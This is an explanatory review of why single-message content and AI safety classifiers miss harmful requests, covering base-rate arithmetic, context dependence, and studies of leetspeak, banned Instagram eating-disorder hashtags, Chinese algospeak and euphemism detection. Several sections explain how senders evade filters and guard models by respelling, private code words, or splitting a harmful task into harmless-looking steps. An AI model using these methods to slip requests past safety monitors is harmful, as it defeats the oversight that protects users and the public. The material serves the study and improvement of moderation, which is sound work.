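# Coded and Split-Up Harmful Requests and the Limits of Single-Input Safety Classifiers

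## What a single-message classifier sees and what it misses

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a platform's rules and removing, hiding or labelling it. Social media companies do this with software, user reports and human reviewers, and companies that run AI chatbots do something similar with users' requests and the chatbots' answers. Much of the software judges one piece of text at a time. An input-level classifier is a program that labels a single message or prompt as allowed or harmful without information about who wrote it, what came before it, or what the reader means to do with it. These classifiers are fast and inexpensive to run, and they catch a lot of harmful material, but they fail predictably when a sender alters the form of a message or splits its content across several messages that look harmless individually.

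Every case of this kind involves a sender who writes a message, a person or AI model meant to understand it, and a filter that checks it and can block it. Evasion works when the addressee understands a meaning that the filter does not detect. On social media, the addressee is a person, often one who shares the sender's slang and interests. In AI misuse, the addressee is a language model. Its reply is a second text that can be checked. The model may also refuse, in which case the harmful request leads to no harm.

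### From text to verdict

The crudest filter blocks any message that contains a string from a word list. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this kind of rule syntactic and contrast it with semantic rules, which concern what a text means. A program can check a syntactic rule with complete certainty, but the rule doesn't test meaning. A list of slurs blocks a historian's message that quotes one and lets through an insult made of ordinary words.

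To build a trained classifier, people label thousands of messages as safe or unsafe, and training adjusts a statistical model until its output separates the two groups. For a new message x, the model computes a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold t. The verdict f(x) is "harmful" if s(x) is at least t, and "allowed" otherwise. Lowering t catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier of this type never receives the policy that the labellers used. It is trained on the policy only indirectly, through what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy requires retraining the classifier.

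A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta developed, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, a list of the categories violated, as NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes. This looks like a judgement in words, but there is a score underneath. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and *TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability of Llama Guard's first word as a score that an operator can threshold. The guard model in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) has this built in. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the program takes the model's raw outputs for "yes" and "no", call them a and b, and computes

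s(x) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Guard models don't always adjust their verdicts to the written policy, though it is meant to let them do so. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges by changing the policy in the instructions and counting how often the verdicts changed with it. The models mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training.

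Reading for meaning still works much better than matching patterns. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that go rogue. A pattern-matching guard flagged 86% of harmful cases (its recall) but also wrongly flagged 78% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A language model acting as judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%.

A prompt filter reads the request before the AI model answers it, and an output filter reads the answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a prompt's label matches the harmfulness of the exchange it leads to. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another model label the 41,944 resulting pairs of prompt and reply. They checked that model's labels against two human annotators. About half the prompts were labeled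 malicious in their source datasets, but only 3.66% of the pairs were labeled harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, about the same as a coin flip. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, because in two of the four datasets "malicious" meant an attempt to hijack the model's instructions, not a request for something dangerous. Still, a prompt filter has to guess what the model will say.

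An output filter can check the reply, but *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) notes that sensitive content can appear in a legitimate discussion, just as a bad purpose can hide behind an innocent-sounding request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore tests an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that produced it.

### Rare harms and false alarms

A reviewer with a queue of flagged messages wants to know what share of the flags are right. That share, the precision, depends on recall and the false-positive rate, and also on the base rate, meaning how common harmful messages are in the traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the formula. With base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

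precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Take 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. So 90 flags out of roughly 1,090 are right, or about 8%. Better recall barely helps: a classifier that caught all 100 would have a precision of 9%. To get half the flags right at 90% recall, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about one in 11,000. The same classifier looks much better when harm is common:

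| Harmful messages per million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined an installation that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions affecting twenty of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector flags every intrusion record. Axelsson expected that, with so many false alarms, nobody would bother to check them.

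Real base rates are low. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence on Facebook of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08%. Requests for help with the most serious harms are presumably much rarer among chatbot prompts. Meta nonetheless reports a precision of around 91% on Facebook, but that figure describes its enforcement as a whole, not any one classifier.

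Running filters in sequence can work better than using any one of them alone. In some domains, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then runs a slower reasoning model on the messages they flag. In the worked example, the slower model would receive 1,090 messages, of which 8% are harmful, instead of a million, of which 0.01% are. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would leave 81 true flags and 10 false ones. This arithmetic optimistically assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. The slower model also can't catch the ten harmful messages that the fast filter missed, because it never receives them.

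Benchmarks tend to obscure this because their builders fill them with harmful cases. For that reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. Even that rate would allow nearly 100,000 false flags per million harmless conversations. However, test builders often choose difficult harmless cases, so a detector may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on the test, according to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026).

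The base rate can even decide which classifier is the better one. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran a set of language models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. (Both are small, older models; the newer gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged about 10% and missed about 19%.) Hu then scores each model by its cost,

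(1 − π)F + πλM,

where M is the share of harmful items missed and λ is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. With λ at 1 and harmful content at 5% or less, the cheapest of the six general-purpose models is OLMo, the one that misses more than half. On Hu's figures, if one message in 10,000 is harmful, an operator would have to count a miss as bad as roughly 1,900 false alarms before a more balanced model became the better buy. For an insult that price is absurd. For help with a weapon it may be low.

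### The same words in two contexts

Better training could in principle fix all of the classifier errors described so far. There is one that it cannot fix.

The classifier computes f(x), a function of the message x alone. Whether the message does harm also depends on the context c (the speaker, the audience, the earlier messages and the intended use), so we write it as m(x, c). Suppose the same x is harmful in context c₁ and harmless in context c₂, so that m(x, c₁) = 1 and m(x, c₂) = 0. Since f(x) has the same value in both contexts, the classifier must either miss the harmful case or flag the harmless one, however large the model behind it.

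The lowest error rate a single-message classifier can achieve depends on the message. Let p be the share of occurrences of x that are harmful. Always allowing x gives an error rate of p, and always flagging it gives 1 − p, so the classifier's error rate on x can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Single-message classifiers work as well as they do because p is close to 0 or 1 for most messages.

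Some messages can't be judged from their text alone. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs single queries with a benign and a malicious scenario. For example, a request to recover deleted text messages is ordinary if the phone is the user's own, but in the malicious scenario the phone is someone else's and the user wants to expose private conversations. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty in real questions people asked chatbots about computer security, where an attacker's query and a defender's can look alike. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) gives the older example of an actor in a play about a murder, whose lines might be illegal off stage.

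Two small counts suggest that the judgment of a message rarely depends on the surrounding conversation. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) had one group of annotators rate 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages in isolation and another group rate them with the conversation in view. The groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments (5.2%), and context could make a comment look worse or better. Kim and colleagues checked 171 security prompts and found 10 (5.8%) that depended on the surrounding conversation.

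Context is arguably a minor matter for everyday traffic, but it may matter much more for harmful messages because they are so rare. Five per cent of a million messages is 50,000, and only 100 of the million are harmful, so every harmful message could be among the ambiguous ones. People trying to evade a classifier also have good reason to choose wording that is nearly always innocent, so their messages are not a random sample. Both counts also consider only the surrounding conversation, not the speaker or the purpose.

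An operator can supply some of c. It knows which product a message came through, which matters because, as Mistral points out, the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. It may also have the earlier messages. The sender's purpose is harder to supply. A sender can state it in the message, which moves that part of c into x, but the statement may be false, since anyone can claim to be a nurse.

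### Encoding and composition

A monitor is any system that watches an interaction and can flag or stop it. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by which part of the interaction it views, when it computes a score, how it computes that score, and its threshold. An input-level classifier is a monitor that views only a single message. A monitor can fail because it incorrectly scores a message it views, or because its view is too narrow to contain the harm.

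Suppose some friends are planning a surprise party for Anna in a group chat that she can read, and Anna has no memory from one message to the next. The friends could write the whole plan in one message in Finnish, which they speak and she does not. This is encoding, which changes the form of a message but leaves its meaning recoverable by the addressee. Anna could read the plan if she learned Finnish. The friends could instead write in plain English, with one message asking who is free on Saturday, another asking to borrow folding chairs, and another recommending a bakery. This is composition, where the meaning is in no single message. Anna would understand every word without discovering the party, and learning Finnish would not help her. When a sender splits a harmful task on purpose, it is called decomposition, which Pramod and colleagues define as a series of requests q₁, …, qₖ that together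 accomplish a harmful goal although no qᵢ does so alone.

A gap like the Finnish one can also arise unintentionally when slang is newer than the classifier's training data. Alloula and colleagues built a set of 194 English prompts around terms and events from after July 2024, designed so that a judge would need to know the new term to tell whether the prompt was safe. Giving the judges a short explanation raised their F1 by 0.06 on average, a relative gain of about 10%. The gain was modest partly because some models already did fairly well without the explanation, perhaps because they had seen the term in training or used clues from the rest of the sentence.

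Explaining coded terms to a classifier does not help it detect a harmful request that has been split into harmless steps. In *AgentHazard* (2026), no guard model flagged more than 5% of harmful tasks from their first step alone. It is hard to call that a misreading, because a step that is harmless on its own should be labeled "allowed". A filter strict enough to flag ordinary requests, such as one for folding chairs, would be useless.

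The two failures are harder to tell apart when the key to an encoding is private. If Anna's friends agree beforehand to call the party "the dentist", a message about the dentist on Saturday reveals the plan only to people who know of the agreement, and the agreement is part of c. A better reader of x cannot find it, because other people write the same words about real dental appointments. Glukhov and colleagues proved a version of this for the outputs of language models: a filter that cannot know which reversible transformations the recipient can undo must, in the worst case, permit everything or nothing. They also argued that permissible pieces can add up to an impermissible whole under almost any rule for judging the pieces. These worst-case results do not show how well filters handle the evasions people actually use. That depends a good deal on how widely the key is known, and people who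 post on social media hoping that strangers will understand them cannot keep it very secret.

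## Altered spellings and banned-word lists

Respelling a word is probably the oldest way to get it past a filter, and it is one of the easiest to counter once someone has noticed the new spelling.

### How a word filter matches strings

Suppose the host of an online quiz wants to stop players from posting the answer, "giraffe", in the chat. The simplest filter changes each message to lower case, splits it at spaces and punctuation, and looks up every piece in a list of banned words. "Is it a Giraffe?" becomes "is", "it", "a" and "giraffe". The filter blocks the message because "giraffe" is on the list.

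If a player types "g1raffe", the lookup finds no match. A computer stores each character as a number, 105 for "i" and 49 for "1", and two strings match only if all their numbers are the same. A person can still read the word because "1" looks like "i", but that resemblance doesn't affect the comparison.

The host could add "g1raffe" to the list, but the list would never be complete. If an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one character, 382 strings made only of the 26 letters are one edit away from "giraffe", and tens of thousands are two edits away. The smallest number of edits that turns one string into another is their edit distance, and a filter can use it to block everything within one edit of a banned word. This works tolerably for "giraffe", because few English words are that close to it, but a ban on "cat" would also block "hat", "car", "cut" and "coat". Searching for the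 banned string inside longer words catches "giraffes", but a ban on "ape" would then also block "grape", "paper" and "landscape".

### Normalisation

Leetspeak, named after "elite", replaces letters with digits and symbols that look like them. It spread on computer bulletin boards in the 1980s, and people used it to show they belonged as well as to disguise words. Gamers still use it, so filters have to undo it, usually through normalisation, which maps variants back to a standard form before checking the text against a list of banned words. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxic game chat, first applies a fixed table that turns 3 into e, 1 into i, and so on.

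With such a table, "g1raffe" becomes "giraffe" and the filter catches it. But "he11o" becomes "heiio", because here each 1 stands for an l. The filter could try both readings of every 1, which gives four candidates for "he11o", and the number doubles with each further ambiguous character. Other rules merge different words. Reducing repeated letters to one lets the filter catch "giraaaffe", provided it applies the same rule to its own list, but also turns "good" into "god". Every normalisation rule treats some set of strings as the same word, and a rule with a larger set catches more variants but also more innocent words.

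In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) measured how well ordinary spell-checkers correct respellings that people really use. They took toxic comments from a public dataset, replaced one important word in each with a variant collected from social media, and kept the 1,339 sentences that crowd workers judged convincing. Four spell-checkers restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. None handled every kind of respelling well. Google's restored 93% of the words with odd capitals but only 32% of those with symbols in place of letters, while a simple open-source program restored 81% of the words with symbols and 48% of those with missing letters. Some writers also hide an insult in capitals inside the name of a political party, and lower-casing the word leaves only the party's name.

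A deeper difficulty is that a word may have no single standard form. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of "labor" and "labour", neither of which is a mistake. They also note that people stretch words like "wow" for emphasis, so a program that corrects the spelling loses information. Slang has no correct spelling to restore unless someone has already written down what it means.

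### Classifiers that split words into pieces

A trained classifier often doesn't tolerate a changed letter, even though it doesn't need an exact match. This is because most language models receive numbers instead of letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model a number for each piece. A common word such as "doctor" may be a single token. The typing error "doctro" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer assembles it from fragments, and what the model learned about "doctor" may not carry over to them. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to such errors than those that always use smaller pieces.

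The disturbance is surprisingly large. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared two kinds of random damage at the same rate, and found that replacing characters changed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. They then tested nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. If a share ε of the text is damaged, the quality of the comparison falls roughly as

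q(ε) / q(0) = e^(−kε),

where k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for deleted words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for replaced characters. At ε = 0.1, a model keeps about 86% of its quality in the first case and only 42–57% in the second. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since replacing one character in ten damages about four in ten five-letter words. It also concerns random damage, whereas a sender who wants to evade a filter damages only the words that matter.

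Which words are altered matters a great deal. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2007 experiment in which errors in up to 40% of the words had little effect on programs that sorted documents by topic. An article about football has dozens of words that indicate its topic, while an insult may have only one word that makes it insulting. In Ye and colleagues' test, altering a single word per sentence lowered the recall of Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, from 81% to 67%. BERT, an older language model that the team had trained on the same kind of comments, detected only 56% of the altered sentences.

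These weaknesses depend partly on a model's age and size. Ye and colleagues also ran four altered sentences from earlier papers through the 2022 version of Perspective, and all four scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One had scored 0.13 when researchers published it in 2017 and now scored 0.86. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with the service's developers having learned from published failures. More recently, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that familiar letter swaps and sound-alike spellings no longer get past detectors built on large language models, because the conventions are so widely known. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, showed that larger models interpret text surprisingly well even when they receive it one character at a time, while the smallest models do much worse. An operator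 who picks a small model as a filter to save money may therefore lose some of this ability.

Training on altered text also helps. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs toxic Korean sentences with disguised versions of them, and models trained on these pairs got better at detecting disguised text without getting worse at detecting plain text. But as Sperduti and Moreo warn, spelling habits change, and no training set can contain every combination of characters.

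Respelling now seems to be a small part of the problem. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied abuse among fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. On the Chinese platform Weibo, nearly 40% of toxic passages were disguised in some way, but only 5% relied on characters that look or sound like others. Slang and memes accounted for 26%. The paper proposes normalising Chinese text by converting it to its pronunciation, then checking whether the result sounds like a known vulgar term.

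### Instagram's banned tags

The best-known record of people respelling words in response to a ban comes from pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) communities, which treat eating disorders as a way of life to maintain. Members found one another on Instagram by searching hashtags. In the spring of 2012, after critical press coverage, Instagram put warnings on some of these tags and stopped returning search results for others, though people could still post them.

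Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study what happened after Instagram banned certain tags. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to near-copies of them. The 17 moderated tags grew into hundreds of variants, with an average of 40 per tag and 107 for one of them. Posts with the new tags received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Mentions of self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts were also more common in these posts than in those from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

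The researchers found 672 variants by writing a search pattern for each original tag and checking the results by hand, which is a kind of normalisation. The new tags were therefore not hard to decode for someone who knew the old ones and had time to look, but each variant worked on Instagram until somebody decoded it.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the data, using edit distance to measure how far each variant was from its original. Over time, variants became more common and more distant. In their regression models, the odds that a post contained a variant four edits away rose by about 4% a week, or between six and eight times over a year. The odds for variants one edit away hardly changed.

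Edit distance is an imperfect measure of how well a tag evades a filter. The most common variant three edits away was a banned tag with three digits on the end, and the most common at four edits also added an underscore. A filter that removed digits and punctuation would catch both, but a well-chosen one-letter change could be harder to reverse.

Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers, whom they defined as people whose first pro-ED post was less than ten weeks old, used variants further from the original spellings than established members did. People who went on to stay for at least ten weeks were also more likely to use variants than those who soon left. Individual members drifted back towards standard spellings over time, but new arrivals moved the community as a whole further away from them. This would be odd if people used variants only to avoid the ban, since the ban applied equally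 to everyone. Newcomers may have used extreme spellings to show that they belonged, as an earlier generation used leetspeak, or to claim a tag of their own. Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some "newcomers" may have been old members whose accounts Instagram had closed, and who would have had the strongest reason to choose a spelling far from the original. The data are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

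#### Did the ban cause it?

Instagram did not assign the ban at random, so something else could have caused the rise in variants, such as a fashion for odd spellings across social media. To test this, Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which had no similar ban. Of 4,043 tweets with a relevant tag, 15.0% contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. Only 23 of the tweets contained a variant more than one edit away from its original.

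The way the researchers gathered the data may explain part of that gap. By 2014 they could not search Instagram for the banned tags, so they began with nine related, still-searchable tags. This made posts that carried only a banned tag harder to find, which would make variants look more common on Instagram. The change over time is better evidence, because the same difficulty affected posts from before and after the ban. The share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram after the ban and did not change significantly on Twitter. The two platforms had different users, and comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Still, the timing, the contrast with Twitter and users' obvious motive make it very likely that the ban caused much of the respelling.

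The university also claimed in its headline that the ban made things worse, but the evidence for that is much weaker. People who learn a new tag to stay in touch are likely to be the most committed members, and they may have been more active and more unwell before the ban. If so, posts with variants would get more likes and contain more distress even if the ban had changed nobody's behaviour. When Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same person and adjusted for the date and the number of tags, using a variant was not significantly related to likes or comments. Variants further from the original spelling did get slightly more likes, but not more comments. Nobody knows how large the community would have become if its original tags had stayed searchable.

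*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who went further than altering spellings and stopped attaching hashtags or other textual clues to their posts. A word filter has nothing to match in a photograph without a caption, and even a human moderator may struggle to decide what the picture promotes.

### Altering words that nobody has banned

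Unlike Instagram's users, who were responding to a real ban, many people alter their wording on a guess about what is moderated. Algospeak is wording altered to avoid real or imagined automated moderation while staying clear to human readers. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) is one of the few large counts of it. It covers 200,913 Chinese "movie-recap" videos, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film, from 96 YouTube channels. Of these channels, 73 also appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with far more followers. The narrators speak normally but alter some words in the captions, so the soundtrack provides the original wording.

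Zhao used software to extract captions from the video image, then used the language model GPT-4o to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters. For example, a caption in a video about *The Hobbit* replaces the second character of "elf" (精灵, pronounced *jingling*) with the letter L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos used at least one of them, but only 30% of channels altered more than a tenth of the dictionary's words when they used them.

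| Topic of the word | Altered uses | Share of all uses that were altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Superlatives and rankings | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.2% |

Narrators predictably alter words for violence and death, but they also alter superlatives such as "first" and "most", which few people would expect a moderator to object to. Zhao traces this to China's advertising law, which forbids absolute claims such as "the best". The law covers advertisements, but narrators alter these words even when they are only describing a plot.

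Creators altered words about killing at a higher rate than any other group of words, but still left about 94% of the uses in their ordinary form. This is hard to reconcile with a strict, uniform ban on the words, though a platform might leave videos containing them up and quietly show those videos to fewer people.

These figures are a lower bound on how often the creators altered their captions. Zhao counted only replacements by Latin letters, leaving out words that a creator split up, skipped, or swapped for an emoji or another expression. The dictionary also excludes letter replacements whose original Zhao could not confidently identify. Topics that creators avoid leave no altered words to count, which may be why the dictionary contains hardly any politically sensitive terms. The bound applies only to movie recaps, which Zhao chose because they are full of text and violence. Zhao expects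 less alteration in videos about pets or education.

#### Advertisements

Videos that the creator interrupted to read out a sponsor's advertisement had an alteration rate 1.3 percentage points lower on average than other videos, after adjusting for caption length and the creator's following. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the rate was 3.1 points lower. Zhao had expected creators with sponsors to alter more words, since they had more to lose if a platform restricted the video.

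The results differed by topic. Compared with videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same day, sponsored videos had fewer alterations of words about poison and drugs (2.6% against 5.4%) and about police (1.3% against 3.3%). But they had more alterations of superlatives (3.0% against 2.2%), which the advertising law makes risky in a sponsored video. So creators may have taken more care where the rule applied. Zhao could not explain why they altered the other words less often. Only 498 videos had advertisements, and a channel's alteration rate did not change detectably after its first advertisement, so it would be unwise to conclude that sponsorship itself makes creators less cautious.

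#### Beliefs and rules

Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape their wording more than the actual moderation does. The clearest support comes from Douyin, where creators kept altering words even though the company had published examples of unnecessary alterations. One of its vice presidents had also said that the restrictions on wording applied only to e-commerce, and had dismissed as a rumour the idea that people had to write "rice" (*mi*) for "money".

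Zhao also restored a 5% sample of the captions to their original wording and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check a text before posting. Together, the tools raised about 4,000 flags, most of them on words that the creators had left alone. At least one tool flagged only 61 (36%) of the 171 words that creators had altered. If creators were following a known list, the tools that sell such lists should have matched their choices more closely. Yet most channels altered words from most of the same topics, which suggests that they had picked up similar ideas about what was dangerous, perhaps from one another.

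The argument has a gap because nobody outside the platforms can observe what they actually moderate. The tools rely on guesses about the rules, and Douyin's public statements may be incomplete. Creators who post the same video on several platforms also have reason to follow the strictest one's rules, so a caption on YouTube may reflect a rule that YouTube does not have. Zhao does show convincingly that the published rules are a poor guide to what people alter. Interviews with TikTok creators also suggest that fear of unpredictable moderation is a motive.

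An altered spelling is therefore a weak sign of harm. Most of the channels in Zhao's study disguised words to retell films. A filter that treated disguised words as more suspicious than plain ones would penalise these channels and give them another reason to believe the rumours.

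## Euphemisms, slang and dog whistles

Americans sometimes call coffee "joe" or "java". Both words are spelled normally, so normalisation doesn't help. A moderator looking for talk about coffee couldn't ban them either, because "Joe" is usually a man's name and "Java" is usually an island or a programming language. "G1raffe" is easier to ban, since few people write it unless they are disguising the word "giraffe".

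Words acquire second meanings in several ways. A euphemism is a mild or ordinary word that stands in for one the speaker would rather not use. Trade slang is the working vocabulary of people who deal in something, who may not mean to hide anything. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* that someone on a drug forum who always wrote "marijuana" instead of "pot" might come across as an undercover policeman.

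A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent public meaning and a second meaning known to an in-group. When an American politician attacks the "cosmopolitan elite", many listeners hear a complaint about well-travelled people and some hear one about Jews. The politician can deny having meant the second. Dog whistles need not be hateful. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn et al., 2023) gives the example of "wonder-working power", which Evangelical Christians recognise as a sign that the speaker is one of them. A writer can also imply hostility while using every word in its dictionary sense, by leaving readers to draw the insulting conclusion.

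Most uses of a dog whistle's words are innocent. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for known dog whistles and found about 7 million matches. They used GPT-4 to sort a random sample of about 100,000 and kept 16,550, or about one in six, as clearly coded. They discarded doubtful cases, so the true share in the sample may be higher. But the Reddit comments came from 45 forums they chose because they were controversial, and the share is presumably much lower in ordinary conversation.

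Zhu and colleagues divide the moderator's job into two tasks. Detection means noticing that a word stands for something on a list of forbidden topics, and identification means working out which thing it stands for. People often detect a euphemism without being able to identify it. For example, a reader who sees a complaint about the purity of a seller's "ice" can tell that the word doesn't mean frozen water, but may not know what it does mean.

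### Comparing a word's use across communities

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, built a program called Cantreader on the idea that a code word has different neighbours in an underground forum than it has elsewhere. "Java" appears near "roast" and "mug" when coffee drinkers write it, and near "code" when programmers do. A program can measure this with word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict the words around a given word. Training gives each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

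cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

If one network is trained on the underground forum and another on ordinary text, a word's two vectors can't be reliably compared, because training starts from random numbers and produces different vectors each time. When Yuan and colleagues trained word2vec twice on the same text, a word's two vectors had an average similarity of only 0.49. They therefore trained a single network on both collections. Each word had a separate input for each collection, but the outputs were shared, which made its two vectors comparable. When they used the same text for both collections, the average similarity rose to 0.98.

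Cantreader compares how words are used on an underground forum, Reddit and Wikipedia. It first drops words that appear in too few distinct contexts, because forum users repost the same passages, which can make a word's count misleading. It then reports a word if its underground use differs from its use on Reddit while its use on Reddit resembles its use on Wikipedia. The second condition removes words that Reddit users use unusually. On Reddit, "damage" mostly refers to video games, so without this condition its ordinary meaning on a drug market would look suspicious. For "popcorn", a name for marijuana on the drug market Silk Road, the similarity was 0.256 between its uses on Silk Road and Reddit and 0.474 between its uses on Reddit and Wikipedia.

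The program groups words by their number of dictionary senses and counts a similarity as low if it is more than 1.65 standard deviations below the group's average. If the similarities follow a bell curve, about 5% of words fall below the threshold whether or not the forum has any jargon, so the rule works best where jargon is common. The similarity given for "popcorn" in the worked example is above every threshold that the paper lists for Silk Road, so the example may come from a different run.

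Cantreader tries to identify a word by finding its category. It takes a tree of categories from Wikidata, a public database, and uses a classifier to predict whether the word is a kind of drug, software and so on. The classifier is trained on known pairs of a word and its category, such as "queen" and "woman". If a category fits, the program tries its subcategories and stops when none of them fits, so the result can be as broad as "drug".

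Yuan and colleagues ran the program on 375,993 threads from four underground forums, and it reported 3,462 words. It found 598 of 774 known jargon terms, a recall of 77%. The researchers then checked 200 reported words that were not among the known terms, and 182 (91%) were real jargon. Both figures measure how well the program detected jargon, not whether it assigned the right category.

Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce this performance, even after writing to Yuan's team several times. On their own collection of drug posts, none of Cantreader's top 20 candidates was on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang, and only 10 of its top 100 were. They found the program very sensitive to its settings. The two results are also not directly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues counted any underground jargon as correct, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted only listed names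 for drugs. Even so, 91% is probably too optimistic for a moderator running the program on new material. The moderator would also need a collection of posts from a forum already known to be criminal.

### Guessing the missing word

Zhu and colleagues' method needs only one collection of posts and a list of plain names for the forbidden things. For example, a moderator who wants to find slang for coffee would start with the word "coffee".

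1. The program collects every sentence that contains "coffee" and blanks out the word.
2. BERT, after further training on the forum's posts, predicts what belongs in each blank. The program keeps a sentence only if a word on the moderator's list is among the five likeliest predictions. "I spilled a hot mug of ___ on my keyboard" would probably stay, and "Where can I buy ___?" would go, because almost anything fits.
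3. For every word c in BERT's vocabulary, the program adds up the probability h that BERT gives c in each remaining sentence m, so that the word's score is w(c) = Σₘ h(c, m).
4. It ranks the words by score.

"Joe" and "java" should rank near the top, but so should "tea". The method typically makes the same error on real data, where it ranked "alcohol" and "cigarettes" high among the candidates for drug slang.

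To identify what "joe" stands for, the program blanks out the word wherever it appears. A first classifier discards sentences unrelated to the topic, such as those about a man named Joe. A second classifier, trained on sentences with the plain names blanked out, chooses the name that best fits each remaining sentence. The program's answer is the name chosen most often.

| Topic | Posts | Correct among top 20 candidates | Correct among top 100 | Right meaning ranked first | Right by chance |
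|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 45% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 45% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 40% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

The detection figures are somewhat too low because the reference lists are incomplete. When the researchers examined ten drug candidates that had been counted as wrong, they judged only five to be real errors. Identifying which drug a euphemism refers to is much harder, because people buy, sell, praise and complain about different drugs in much the same words. The second classifier picked the right drug for only 24% of single sentences. Voting across sentences helps only if the classifier's mistakes are spread over different drugs.

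The method did badly in a preliminary trial on hate speech. "Pot" always means marijuana, but people on the forum used racial slurs interchangeably with general swearwords, so the surrounding sentence gave little indication of which word was missing. Zhu and colleagues expect their method to withstand deliberate evasion fairly well, because a sender would have to change the whole sentence, and the reader might then not understand it. They had no data to test this.

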